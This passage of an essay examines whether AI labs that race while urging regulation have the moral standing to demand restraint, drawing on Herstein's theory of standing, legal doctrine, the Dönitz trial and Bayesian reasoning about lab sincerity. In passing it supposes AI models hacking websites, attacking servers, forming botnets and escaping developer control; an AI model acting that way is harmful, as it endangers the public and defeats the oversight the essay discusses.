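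A partly reformed lab could have partial standing if standing is moral authority, which clearly comes in degrees because esteem does. This is less obvious on the other accounts. Fritz and Miller treat standing as a right that a person either has or has forfeited, and Todd sets a threshold of commitment, so a company that moves closer to the threshold gains no standing until it crosses it. But each of them ties standing to a particular norm, and the "be better" account also ties it to a particular target. A lab may then be entitled to blame one competitor for careless testing but not another, and to blame neither for moving too fast. It would have a full right to make some complaints and no right to make others, which may look like partial standing from outside.

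## Whether a demand for law requires standing

A lab that has lost the right to blame its rivals may still want them or Congress to act. Much of what the racing labs published in 2026 asked for action without blaming anyone in particular. Whether hypocrisy weakens such requests is a separate question from whether it takes away the right to blame.

*Understanding Standing* (Herstein, 2017) gives an account of standing that covers requests, demands and orders as well as blame. It begins with Recep Tayyip Erdogan, the president of Turkey, condemning the Syrian dictator Bashar al-Assad for using chemical weapons and demanding that he stop, although Erdogan's own army was suspected of using them. Herstein thinks that Erdogan is right about what Assad must do but lacks the standing to demand it. Assad may therefore ignore the demand, but he must still stop, because the killing of civilians already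 gave him overwhelming reason to.

Those deaths are an independent reason for him to stop. Erdogan's demand is meant as a *directive-reason*, which is a reason you have only because somebody has told or asked you to do something. When an audience shouts "Encore!", the pianist gains a new reason to go on playing. When it shouts "Bravo!", she only learns that people are enjoying themselves, which was already a reason to go on. Advice is like "Bravo!", since a doctor who mentions your blood pressure is pointing to a reason that already existed.

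Someone who *deflects a demand* declines to count the fact that this speaker made it as a reason to comply. Other reasons to comply remain. Herstein adds that the target may do this without first considering whether the demand has merit. Condemnation includes a demand, but it also asserts that an act is wrong and expresses the speaker's feelings about it. Only the demand can be deflected, and the assertion may be true whoever makes it. Herstein complains that people abuse the practice by dismissing every reason at once. Assad would be doing so if he answered a demand to stop using chemical weapons with "you use them too" and went on gassing people.

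Someone who makes a demand wants the other person to comply at least partly because he asked, which is why it can be mildly insulting when a friend grants a request for some unrelated reason. A lab that demands, on grounds of safety, that a rival delay its model has little reason to care why the rival does so, since the public is just as safe if the rival has its own reasons.

### Why the demand is not void

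Herstein considers four explanations of what happens to a demand when the speaker lacks standing. The most popular is that the demand becomes void, so Erdogan fails to give Assad the reason he is trying to give. Piovarchy's comparison with an invalid order fits this explanation.

Against this, Herstein describes parents who smoke and beg their adult daughter not to start. She may answer "you too" and ignore them, but she could also rationally overlook the hypocrisy and stay off cigarettes because they asked. If the request were void, she would have no request to act on.

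The daughter may be acting only to spare her parents distress, so Herstein compares her with a twin who also wants to smoke and knows how upset their parents would be, but with whom they never pleaded. Suppose the parents' distress alone doesn't outweigh the pleasure of smoking, but their distress and a plea together do. Then only the daughter who heard the plea is obligated not to smoke. If hypocrisy made the plea void, the twins would be in the same position, and Herstein finds that hard to believe.

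His other argument against this explanation is less convincing. He thinks that if the daughter does take up smoking, she still owes it to her parents not to smoke in front of them, and that pointing out their hypocrisy doesn't release her from this lesser duty. He infers that the original request must still have some force. But ordinary courtesy would also explain why she shouldn't smoke in front of people it upsets.

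Perhaps hypocrisy is instead a reason against complying, to be weighed against the request. Herstein replies that people don't weigh the two. A friend who always refuses to drive anyone to the airport asks you to drive her there tomorrow, and you tell her she is in no position to ask. If you were weighing, you would say this less readily to a close friend than to a distant one, because a close friend's request normally counts for more, but you could say it as readily to either.

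Or perhaps the request remains a reason but becomes optional, like the appeal of a second dessert. Herstein thinks this is nearer the truth, but nobody is ever obliged to have the dessert, so this view can't explain why we might tell the daughter, "I know that you may ignore them, but you mustn't."

He concludes that lack of standing gives the target a *permission to exclude* the demand from deliberation, however weighty it is. The idea comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. If you promise to meet a friend at the pub and are then invited to a dinner you would enjoy more, the promise gives you a reason to disregard the dinner. Unlike a promise, a speaker's hypocrisy permits you to exclude the rival consideration but doesn't require it.

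This makes standing different from authority. Herstein accepts the surprising consequence that a legitimate government could issue a valid command without having the standing to issue it, and that its citizens might then permissibly disregard it. But he describes how the practice works without settling whether it is justified. He suspects that it is justified by values that intrusion damages, such as autonomy, privacy and close relationships, and that we put up with some bad decisions for their sake. That is plausible when a young woman is deciding whether to smoke, but much less so when a company is deciding whether to release a dangerous model, because most of the people a bad decision would hurt are outside the company.

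### Five things a lab can do

A lab that wants AI development to slow down can blame a rival, demand that the rival slow down, offer to slow down alongside it, petition a legislature, or give evidence to one. Hypocrisy affects these acts differently.

| Act | Addressee | Does it rely on the lab's authority? | What hypocrisy removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blaming a rival | The rival, often with the public listening | Yes | The claim to an answer or to remorse |
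| Demanding that a rival slow down | The rival | Yes, unless the lab has a separate right, for example under a contract | The demand as a reason to slow down; the danger is still a reason |
| Offering mutual restraint | The rivals who would join | No; it relies on the lab's ability to keep its side | Nothing, though rivals may ask for firmer guarantees |
| Petitioning a legislature | Legislators | No, unless the lab asks for deference | Any claim to moral leadership |
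| Giving evidence | Legislators or their committees | No; it relies on credibility | No right to speak, though perhaps some trust |

Unlike blame, a demand can come before anyone has done wrong. If lab A hears that lab B plans to test its next model for only three days, it can demand six weeks of testing without indignation. Lab B may deflect the demand if lab A also tests its models for only three days. But lab B could not deflect the demand so easily if its model were likely to attack lab A's servers, because lab A would then be defending itself, like the passenger in Yaure's speeding car.

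An offer works differently. If the friend who never gives anyone a lift offers to drive you next Tuesday in exchange for a lift tomorrow, "You're in no position to ask" is no longer much of an answer, because she isn't asking for a favour. You may still doubt her reliability, but a deposit would settle that. Similarly, nobody tells a general that he has no standing to propose a ceasefire because his own guns are still firing. He would have less to offer if they had already stopped. A lab that proposes a joint slowdown while it is racing is in the same position, provided that it says what it would do if the others agreed.

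A speaker needs even less standing to give evidence. In 1963 Joseph Valachi, a member of the Mafia serving a life sentence for murder, told a Senate subcommittee how the organisation worked. He was in no position to condemn organised crime, but the senators only needed to know whether he was telling the truth. Herstein deals only with reasons to act, though he believes that his analysis also applies to reasons for belief. If it does, a committee could refuse to take a hypocrite's word for something, but it would still be foolish to ignore his documents. How far to trust his word is a question about his credibility.

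Amodei's September essay combines several of these acts. His statement that every frontier company, including Anthropic, should treat the Hugging Face incident as its own is a demand. His proposal of common limits is an offer, his call on governments to make other companies admit evaluators is a petition, and his admission of incidents at Anthropic is evidence. A critic who objects that he is in no position to say these things may be right only about the demand.

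### Petitions

Suppose Anna, the smoker, writes to the city council in favour of a ban on smoking in bars. She wants to change how smokers behave, but she is addressing the councillors, who have to decide what is best for the city, including the bar staff who breathe the smoke. They would face the same decision if a non-smoker had written. Passing the ban wouldn't be a favour to Anna, so they can't punish her for smoking by rejecting it.

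The same reasoning applies to Congress. Legislators owe protection to the public, not to the petitioner. Even if they set aside Anthropic's wish for a law, they still have a duty to consider whether AI is dangerous enough to need one, so there may be nothing to deflect. Herstein suggests that a person's private life makes it reasonable to fend off interference, but a legislature has no private life of that sort, and its job includes listening to unwelcome requests about public dangers.

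The First Amendment to the American constitution protects the right to petition whether or not the petitioner has a clean record, and prisoners rely on it when they complain about their prisons. A hypocrite also typically exempts himself from a standard that he applies to others, whereas a lab that asks for a law covering every developer is asking the government to end the lab's own exemption. That defence fails if the lab has drafted the law so that it hurts other developers more than the lab itself.

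There is some reason to think that a demand for law does require standing. Herstein counts requesting and urging as directives, and representatives sometimes treat a request as a reason in itself. If ten thousand constituents write to ask for a pedestrian crossing, the number of letters matters as well as the number of accidents. A company has no vote, but a senator may want to oblige a large employer or a firm he admires. To the extent that he would support the bill because Anthropic wants it, Anthropic's hypocrisy is a good reason for him to stop giving weight to what it wants.

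A petition can also carry blame. If the head of lab A tells a Senate committee that lab B tested its last model for three days, he is blaming lab B in front of people who can punish it. Lab B may ask who he is to complain. The senators are in a different position because he isn't accusing them. Herstein does say that someone who condemns a wrongdoer urges third parties to act against the wrongdoer, so the senators might deflect that urging. They would still have to deal with the fact that a powerful model was tested for only three days.

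Finally, a petitioner may claim moral leadership. In November Amodei presented Anthropic's voluntary measures as showing that it believes in his principles, and wrote that it had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Some of these measures require substantial resources. According to InfoCom, Anthropic has already moved dozens of technical employees to work on alignment, security and monitoring, and will move more than 100 others. But the claim to lead also irritates people. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the essay as a request that the government impose Amodei's own rules on every frontier company, and says he "touted" Anthropic's voluntary adoption of some of them.

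A lab can cite its voluntary adoption of a rule as evidence that the rule is practicable. The lab's character is irrelevant to that evidence, just as a bridge that stands up is good evidence about bridges even if its engineer is dishonest. A lab can also cite voluntary adoption as a reason to let it tell other companies how to behave, and hypocrisy damages that argument. If it asks Congress for deference because it is the responsible one, it makes its own conduct part of the case, and opponents can fairly bring up its release schedule.

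One can test how far a petition relies on standing by deleting the signature and every sentence about the signatory's merits. Amodei's five principles would lose no premise, and Representative Casar could send them to his colleagues under his own name, perhaps with a note that they are too weak. They would lose only the suggestion that Anthropic's record entitles it to special attention. Stanton reports that Democrats will take control of both houses in January, and attention matters because the new committees will have to choose whom to hear first. They might well begin with people whom AI systems have harmed, or with experts who don't work for a lab, but they would have the same reason to do so if Anthropic had never released a model in haste.

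If Congress passed a law that Anthropic had asked for, other labs such as OpenAI could not use Anthropic's request as an excuse to disobey it, because the command would come from Congress. Herstein's odd case of a valid command without standing would arise only if the state were the hypocrite, for instance if it forbade companies to train certain models while its own agencies went on training them. The companies might then have a grievance against the state, but that would not make the models any safer.

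### Who should set the pace

Dave Karpf, who has spent years criticising technology executives' manifestos, argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the AI industry should not shape its own regulation, even if its leaders have good intentions. This objection is easy to mistake for a complaint about standing, but Karpf believes that Amodei means what he says and agrees with him that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom.

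Karpf's claim is about who should hold power, and it would apply even to a lab with a perfect record. A developer that had never rushed a release or broken a promise would have full standing to blame its rivals, but Karpf would still not let it decide how fast the industry may go. Similarly, an honest plaintiff may bring a claim and give evidence for it, but may not also judge the case.

Karpf mentions that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share offering. He uses this as evidence of which motive prevails when Amodei's concern for safety conflicts with his commercial ambitions, rather than as the familiar charge of hypocrisy. Which motive prevails matters much more if Amodei is to have power over the outcome than if he is only making suggestions. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, likewise calls Amodei "mostly honest" and still finds important flaws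 in his plan.

Karpf's main example is embedded evaluators. He asks who would pay them, since he keeps seeing advertisements for entry-level jobs at Anthropic at around $400,000 a year. If people who have invested in Anthropic pay the evaluators similar sums, the evaluators are hardly independent. If the evaluators earn a fifth as much while doing similar work beside Anthropic's staff, they will eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf also rejects the comparison with bank supervisors, because banks admit supervisors under threat of heavy government fines. Without that threat, he thinks, the evaluators would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in scandal.

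Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, would prefer regulators who are the industry's adversaries. He writes that if the law held AI companies liable when their products hacked websites, and regulators enforced it strictly, the companies would slow down to avoid ruinous fines. He doesn't expect the companies to ask for such penalties.

Karpf was not quite fair in writing that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, because the September essay had already called on governments to require other companies to have evaluators. The November proposals would add legal powers to stop a developer and would leave its existing liability in place. This answers much of the objection to voluntary monitoring, but it doesn't settle who would pay the evaluators.

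Karpf also says that Amodei wants the government to mandate what Anthropic already does, which would give the company an advantage over its competitors. This claim fits the proposals for evaluators and risk assessments fairly well, but not the proposed speed limit on self-improvement, which is much stricter than the one Anthropic plans to try. Karpf's main point would hold even if every proposal hurt Anthropic, since a company can be wrong about what the public needs without being selfish. Legislators can follow Karpf's advice and still learn from the labs, whose engineers know things that officials do not, by hearing Amodei as a petitioner and a witness while having somebody else draft the law.

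### Unclean hands and the trial of Dönitz

In equity, the branch of English and American law in which judges have discretion to grant remedies such as injunctions, a claimant must come "with clean hands". A judge may reject a claim that would otherwise succeed because the claimant has behaved badly. This looks very much like a rule about standing.

The rule applies only when the misconduct is closely connected with the matter before the court, so a claimant doesn't need to have led a blameless life, as the United States Supreme Court explained in *Keystone Driller v. General Excavator* (1933). A more important limit is that misconduct may not bar a claim that serves the public interest. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), Christine McKennon, who was 62, sued a newspaper for age discrimination after it dismissed her. The newspaper then learned that she had copied confidential documents,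 and said it would have dismissed her for that alone. The Court allowed her claim to go ahead because such lawsuits deter discrimination as well as compensating the person who sues. But it held that her misconduct could limit what she recovered. In general, an employee in her position could not get her job back, and could recover lost wages only up to the date the employer discovered the misconduct.

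McKennon's conduct thus affected her remedy but not the ban on age discrimination by employers. A legislator could treat a racing lab the same way. The lab's record is a poor reason to deny the public a safety law, but a fairly good reason to deny the lab a subsidy, a seat on the advisory board or an exemption for its existing models.

The public interest can also count against a claimant. In *Precision Instrument v. Automotive Maintenance Machinery* (1945), a company tried to enforce patents although it knew that perjury had tainted one of the applications. The Supreme Court refused to help, saying that the clean hands rule matters even more where the public has an interest, as it does in patents because they are government-granted monopolies. The two decisions are consistent, because in each the Court asked what the public stood to gain or lose. They suggest that what a lab asks for matters.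 If David Sacks is right that the labs' rules would mainly shut out small competitors, the labs are asking for something closer to a patent than to protection from discrimination, and Congress should be more suspicious of the request.

The Nuremberg judgment on Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded Germany's submarines and later its whole navy, concerns a rule that both sides had broken. The London Protocol of 1936 normally barred submarines from sinking a merchant ship before moving the people on board to a place of safety. The prosecution charged Dönitz with ignoring this rule. His lawyer, Otto Kranzbühler, obtained written answers from Admiral Chester Nimitz, who confirmed that American submarines had waged unrestricted warfare in the Pacific from the day the United States entered the war.

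Kranzbühler argued that the Americans had acted lawfully and that their practice showed how navies understood the law. He took care not to argue that they were just as guilty. The tribunal accepted only part of the defence. It did not hold Dönitz guilty for his attacks on armed British merchant ships, but it found that he had broken the Protocol, in particular by having neutral ships sunk without warning in zones Germany had declared. It said it had not based his sentence on these breaches, citing Nimitz's answers and a British order of May 1940 to sink all vessels on sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. Dönitz received ten years on other grounds.

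Allied practice therefore affected the punishment, but the Protocol remained in force and still protected sailors. One can read the effect on the punishment as a point about standing, since it would have been ugly for the Allies to punish a man for what their own admirals had done. One can also read it as fairness to the defendant, because a commander has more excuse for fighting in a certain way when his enemies do the same.

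The comparison with AI is imperfect, because the tribunal was judging past acts and a statute on AI would apply to future ones. Congress can forbid reckless training next year without punishing anybody for this year's. But if a regulator later fined one lab for a practice it had tolerated at all the others, that lab would have a respectable argument for a smaller fine, though not for repealing the rule.

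### The Chinese reply

The Allies could try Dönitz because they had won the war. The United States has no such power to impose a slowdown on Chinese laboratories. China would have to comply with the slowdown, so its response to Amodei raises a difficulty that Congress doesn't face.

On 14 September the Global Times, a Chinese state-backed newspaper, called Amodei's first essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China (The Straits Times, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, 2026). The editorial described what it called a silent AI cold war as "hypocritical and short-sighted" (NDTV, *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*). Two days later Ma Jihua, a telecommunications expert, made the accusation of hypocrisy more directly, saying that companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running" (Qi, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium'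 is not real conflict*, 2026).

If an American lab or official demanded that Chinese developers stop while American ones carried on, Beijing could deflect the demand much as Assad could deflect Erdogan's. Beijing would find it harder to reply that Chinese AI is none of America's business, because a Chinese model that escaped its developers' control could do damage anywhere. Herstein illustrates that reply with a French campaign to abolish the British monarchy, in which France has no stake.

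But Amodei demands very little of China in his plan. According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he wants Washington not to sell China advanced chips or the machinery for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres. A refusal to sell works whether or not the buyer respects the seller, so Beijing has nothing to deflect. The plan's last step, an attempt at coordination between governments, is an offer rather than a demand, though Beijing may find it a bad one.

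The editorial's most serious complaint is that Amodei wants to strangle Chinese development and widen the gap before negotiating a slowdown, as La Opinión's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE.UU* (2026) reports. Such an agreement would preserve an American lead, and China would have reason to reject it even if the person proposing it had never built a model. Amodei answers that a bigger lead would give American companies room to be careful. That may persuade Congress, but it gives China no reason to accept second place. To persuade China, he would need to offer limits on both sides that each can verify.

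Beijing also complains of a double standard over distillation, which is training a smaller model on a stronger model's answers. American officials have accused Chinese companies of copying American technology this way, and Beijing replies that the whole industry does it. If so, American firms that distil other companies' models have weak standing to be indignant when Chinese companies do the same. But the complaint has no bearing on whether both countries should slow down.

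The Chinese critics also have interests, so if interest disqualified people from discussing restraint, neither China nor the United States could take part. People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) reprints a report that attributes the American proposals to fear of competition. Qi cites the Stanford AI Index, which found that the best American models led the best Chinese ones by only 2.7 per cent. A competitor that close behind benefits from continuing the race, just as the leader benefits from freezing it.

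Beijing has its own reasons to fear an uncontrolled AI, and they don't depend on who is asking for regulation. The Global Times acknowledged this when it warned that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI worldwide. A botnet of the kind Amodei describes would infect Chinese computers too. By the end of November, the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, without the two governments first having to agree on which of them was hypocritical.

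## How far conduct should change trust in the demander

A Senate committee that hears Dario Amodei as a witness has to decide how much to accept on his word. Some of what he says is *argument*, which requires no trust. When he argues that no firm can slow down enough by itself, he gives reasons that the senators can check or ask someone else to check. Other statements are *testimony*, and how far the senators should accept them depends on his credibility. When he tells them that Anthropic had planned to start training its next model in November and put it off until January, they have little to check, and their main reason to believe him is his word.

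Labs often mix argument with testimony. Tech Trenches, a programmer's blog that is very critical of Anthropic, reports that by the company's own count Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Such figures support the argument that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that a law should limit how fast it does so. Anyone can assess that argument, but the figure is testimony, because Anthropic does the counting and decides what "leading" means. A sceptic can keep the argument and look for a better source for the figure.

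Aikin treats a speaker's habitual failure to follow his own advice as evidence of insincerity. The strength of that evidence depends on what a sincere speaker would have done in the same position.

### Two senators and a warning

Bayes' rule, which earlier helped to compare trapped labs with greedy ones, can put a number on this. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × P(evidence | hypothesis true) / P(evidence | hypothesis false)

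The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. Evidence with a ratio of 1 changes nothing, and the further the ratio is from 1, the more the evidence matters. All the probabilities in this example are invented.

A lab is sincere, as the term is used here, if it believes its own warnings and wants regulation because of them. Suppose a senator starts with a probability of 0.5 that a lab is sincere, which is odds of 1, and then learns that it is racing. An insincere lab would certainly race. She thinks a sincere one would race with probability 0.9, because stopping alone achieves little. Her odds fall to 0.9, and her probability that the lab is sincere falls to 0.9/1.9, or about 0.47. Her colleague also starts at 0.5, but he thinks a lab that believed such warnings would usually stop, so he puts the probability of a sincere lab racing at 0.2. His odds fall to 0.2 and his probability to about 0.17.

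The senators agree about what the lab did but disagree about what a sincere lab would do. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports Sacks's challenge that the labs don't need Washington's permission to slow down. Continuing to race shows that a lab is bluffing only if a sincere lab would probably have slowed down by now, as the second senator assumes. He has a good case when the lab demands measures it could adopt alone, such as publishing risk reports, but the first senator has the better case when it demands a shared limit on pace.

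Next, the lab warns them that AI is dangerous. Both senators had put the probability of the danger at 0.3. They think a sincere lab would warn with probability 0.8 if the danger were real and 0.2 if it were not, since sincere people make mistakes. An insincere lab would warn with probability 0.7 either way, because warnings suit its purposes. For the first senator, the probability of hearing a warning is therefore

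- 0.47 × 0.8 + 0.53 × 0.7, or about 0.75, if the danger is real
- 0.47 × 0.2 + 0.53 × 0.7, or about 0.46, if it is not.

The ratio is about 1.6, which raises her estimate of the danger from 0.3 to 0.41. If she had never heard about the racing, the warning would have raised it to 0.42, so the lab's conduct has made almost no difference to her estimate. Her colleague's ratio is only about 1.16, and his estimate rises to 0.33.

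Finally, suppose somebody shows them public evidence that they can have experts examine, such as the logs of an incident, and that this evidence is four times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. By itself, it raises their probability that the danger is real from 0.3 to 0.63, whoever presents it. The word of a lab they knew to be sincere would raise it just as much, because its probability is also four times as high if the danger is real (0.8 rather than 0.2).

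| | First senator | Second senator |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a sincere lab would race | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Belief that the lab is sincere, after it races | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Belief in the danger after the warning alone | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Belief in the danger after the public evidence alone | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Belief in the danger after both | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Even if the second senator became certain that the lab was insincere, he would only go back to 0.3. Its warning would then give him no information, so he would have no reason to go lower.

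### When the arithmetic fails

That limit depends on the assumption that an insincere lab warns as often when there is no danger as when there is. An insincere lab might instead hide a real danger to avoid lawsuits and talk about imaginary ones to impress investors. If it would warn with probability 0.4 when the danger was real and 0.7 when it wasn't, a warning should slightly lower the second senator's estimate of the danger, to 0.24. Labs that disclose their own models' break-ins don't look much like this, but a hearer who suspects a lab of behaving this way can reasonably treat its warning as evidence against the danger.

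The example also assumes that a lab's decision to race depends on its sincerity and not on the danger. But labs know things about their models that the public doesn't. Suppose a sincere lab would race with probability 0.9 if there were no danger but only 0.2 if the danger were real. Racing is then evidence against the danger. If the probability that the lab is sincere again starts at 0.5, the racing and the warning cancel out, and the estimate of the danger stays at about 0.3. This supports sceptics who say that insiders don't act as though they believe their own forecasts.

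A lab's continued building is evidence that it doubts the danger only if a sincere lab would stop alone once it was sure of the danger. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. Anyone who believes this promise should infer from the continued building that he considers the danger manageable, which is also what he says. This inference counts against reports that he believes disaster is nearly certain, but it does little to undermine his actual claim that development at the present speed is too risky.

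A sincere lab can also be a poor judge of danger. Suppose it were so easily alarmed that it warned with probability 0.6 even when there was no danger. The first senator's estimate would then rise only to 0.33, the same as her colleague's in the original example. How often a lab's forecasts have come true may therefore matter as much as whether its executives mean them.

Public evidence should count in full only if the hearer can check it and the presenter has not selected it. Suppose a lab ran twenty tests and published only the one that alarmed people. That result would be much less than four times as likely if the danger were real than if it were not. The warning must also be independent of the evidence. If the lab is warning people because of the same incident whose logs it shows them, the estimates of 0.73 and 0.67 count that incident twice.

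Finally, no lab is simply sincere or insincere, because its employees want different things. It may be sincere about the danger while its lobbyists push for details in the regulation that serve its interests.

### A dropped pledge and a delayed training run

Racing is weak evidence about whether a lab sincerely wants regulation, because sincere and insincere labs both race. Conduct is better evidence if one kind of lab would do it much more often than the other. Such conduct is usually voluntary, requires some sacrifice and can be checked.

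Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic had withdrawn its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its February 2026 policy, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Daily Sabah says the new policy has two columns, one for what Anthropic will avoid even if others don't, and one for what it thinks the whole industry should avoid but won't commit to avoiding alone.

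A sincere lab afraid of its rivals might well drop such a pledge and ask for a law instead, but so might an insincere lab preparing to sell shares, and Anthropic announced a preliminary filing for its offering in June. The change is therefore weak evidence of whether the company believes in the danger, but it does show that a voluntary commitment lasts only until Anthropic revises it. A senator can believe that Amodei sincerely intends to stop if AI proves too dangerous and still not rely on him to do so. In Anthropic's favour, a company that wanted only the reputation could have kept the pledge on paper until it had to break it.

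In June Anthropic proposed that the whole industry should be able to suspend frontier development temporarily, as long as no competitor took advantage of the pause. Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", since at least one rival would always refuse. That may be too pessimistic, but a promise is poor evidence of sincerity if the company doesn't expect to have to keep it.

The delay in training is potentially better evidence, because it sets Anthropic back whatever its rivals do. But Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know it happened. No outsider saw the original November date or will see the training begin in January, and Anthropic alone decides when the work on security and alignment is good enough. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing products, including two models ten days before the shares began trading.

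The blogger nevertheless believes that something changed. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, Anthropic had already told investors that it chose to delay the first stage of training "for more than a month" to protect its model weights from theft. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it. A false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences, so an insincere company has much more reason to avoid one there than in an essay. The blogger complains that Anthropic presented the same fact to investors as a risk and to the public as leadership. But one would hope that an honest company tells different audiences the same facts, and Anthropic told investors first.

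The delay is therefore probably real, though its motive is less clear. A sacrifice is good evidence of sincerity only if an insincere company would be unwilling to make it. On the day Amodei announced the delay, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9%, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If investors reward delays, insincere companies will announce them too. However, MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy it, so the rise may have had little to do with the announcement.

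Some of the work done during the delay would also suit a company that cared only about profit. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues and set up restricted computing clusters that make its weights harder to steal. Any firm would protect its most valuable property. Profit does not explain as easily why Anthropic has moved employees to alignment and monitoring from the teams that make its models more capable.

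Amodei has also pointed to a bigger sacrifice, writing on X in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Outsiders can check a claim like this more easily, by comparing what rival labs released in those months. But Mowshowitz warns that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing because it is forced to, in ways that are not obvious. For example, Washington made the company suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, and obeying that order is not evidence that the company acted on principle.

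Anthropic could make its restraint easier to verify with little effort. An outside evaluator with access to the records of its computing clusters could confirm that no large training run had started before January. The same records would show whether anyone had used a new model for forbidden work during the 14-day wait the company is trying out. Safety research is exempt from the wait, and Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei suggests an evaluator could judge this, but that he does not say anyone checks. If Anthropic published an outsider's confirmation, the public would no longer have to take its word for the delay. A company that had not waited would also be unlikely to agree to the check.

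### What the evaluators were able to publish

METR's researchers worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They estimated that the capabilities of Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They also estimated that about 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. This is much better evidence for Amodei's claim about self-improvement than Anthropic's own figure of 26%, because METR doesn't sell Claude.

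Letting METR in is some evidence that Anthropic is sincere, since a lab with a lot to hide would be less willing to do it. The published result is weaker evidence because, although it was a little embarrassing for a company that wants the industry to slow down, it also supported Anthropic's case for a speed limit. Anthropic would have gained more credibility by letting METR publish something that damaged that case.

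According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers of the report therefore have to take METR's word for much of it, which is a real improvement on taking Anthropic's word but is still testimony. The redactions alone don't show whether Anthropic is being honest, because a lab might black out passages either to protect trade secrets or to conceal failures. It would help to know whether the redactions were justified. *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposes that evaluators see the full risk report and publish a judgement on whether the company's redactions were appropriate. Anthropic could let its own evaluators publish such judgements on redactions to anything they write about the company, without waiting for Congress.

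Mowshowitz found that the evaluators still lack the full access Anthropic promised, partly because it would expose trade secrets. This is only weak evidence that the promise was insincere, since well-meaning people also underestimate what keeping a promise will require. If access hasn't improved in a year, after Anthropic has had time to arrange for confidentiality, that explanation will be harder to accept.

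### OpenAI in Brussels and Washington

OpenAI's lobbying over the European Union's AI Act is the most awkward part of its history. In *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023), Billy Perrigo of Time reported that the company had pressed European officials to soften the draft law while Sam Altman was publicly calling for regulation. OpenAI had argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as high-risk. Yet according to Daily Sabah, OpenAI began calling that same year for an international authority, like the one for nuclear energy, with power to limit the growth of AI's capabilities.

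A company can consistently believe that a future superintelligence would need strict control and that its present chatbot needs very little. But one would also expect these positions from a company that welcomed rules for products it did not yet sell and resisted rules for products it did. The lobbying is therefore some reason to discount OpenAI's advice about how to regulate its current products, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the company fears superintelligence.

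By 2026 OpenAI had put more in writing. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the blueprint for a federal framework that the company published on 2 June, the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. The blueprint proposes what OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", which would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. This request is specific enough for outsiders to compare with what the company's lobbyists say in private.

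OpenAI's statement of 30 November is much less informative, because it is so vague that an insincere company could make the same promise and give up almost nothing. Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and they asked other frontier labs to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches points out that the statement contains no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body.

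OpenAI may have changed its mind as its models became more dangerous, so it would be unfair to treat its lobbying over the European law as proof of what it wants now. The best test is how it behaves when a bill would restrict a model it already sells. If it supports such a bill in public while its lobbyists try to remove the restriction, the old suspicion will be justified again.

### The line at 10²⁵ operations

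Sacks more specifically accuses Anthropic of lobbying for a rule that would burden its smaller competitors. The rule's threshold is based on the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that a threshold of 10²⁵ is about a hundred times below the roughly 10²⁷ FLOPs of the leading models.

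Sacks goes further in remarks quoted in OhmyNews' *AI 속도조절론의 속내는 '인류 보호'가 아닌 경쟁자 제거?*. He says a start-up that merely adapts someone else's freely available model of that size "presumably inherits the full weight of the regime". He calls the regulatory capture obvious and asks whether Amodei knows what his own lobbyists are doing.

This argument leaves out a condition in Anthropic's published proposals. Under the June 2026 framework, the rules apply only to a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also says the rules should apply "only" above both thresholds. A start-up with $5 million in revenue would therefore be exempt, whatever model it adapted. Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with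 state governments, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED replied that a handful of promising start-ups arguably could, because a competitive model now costs billions of dollars.

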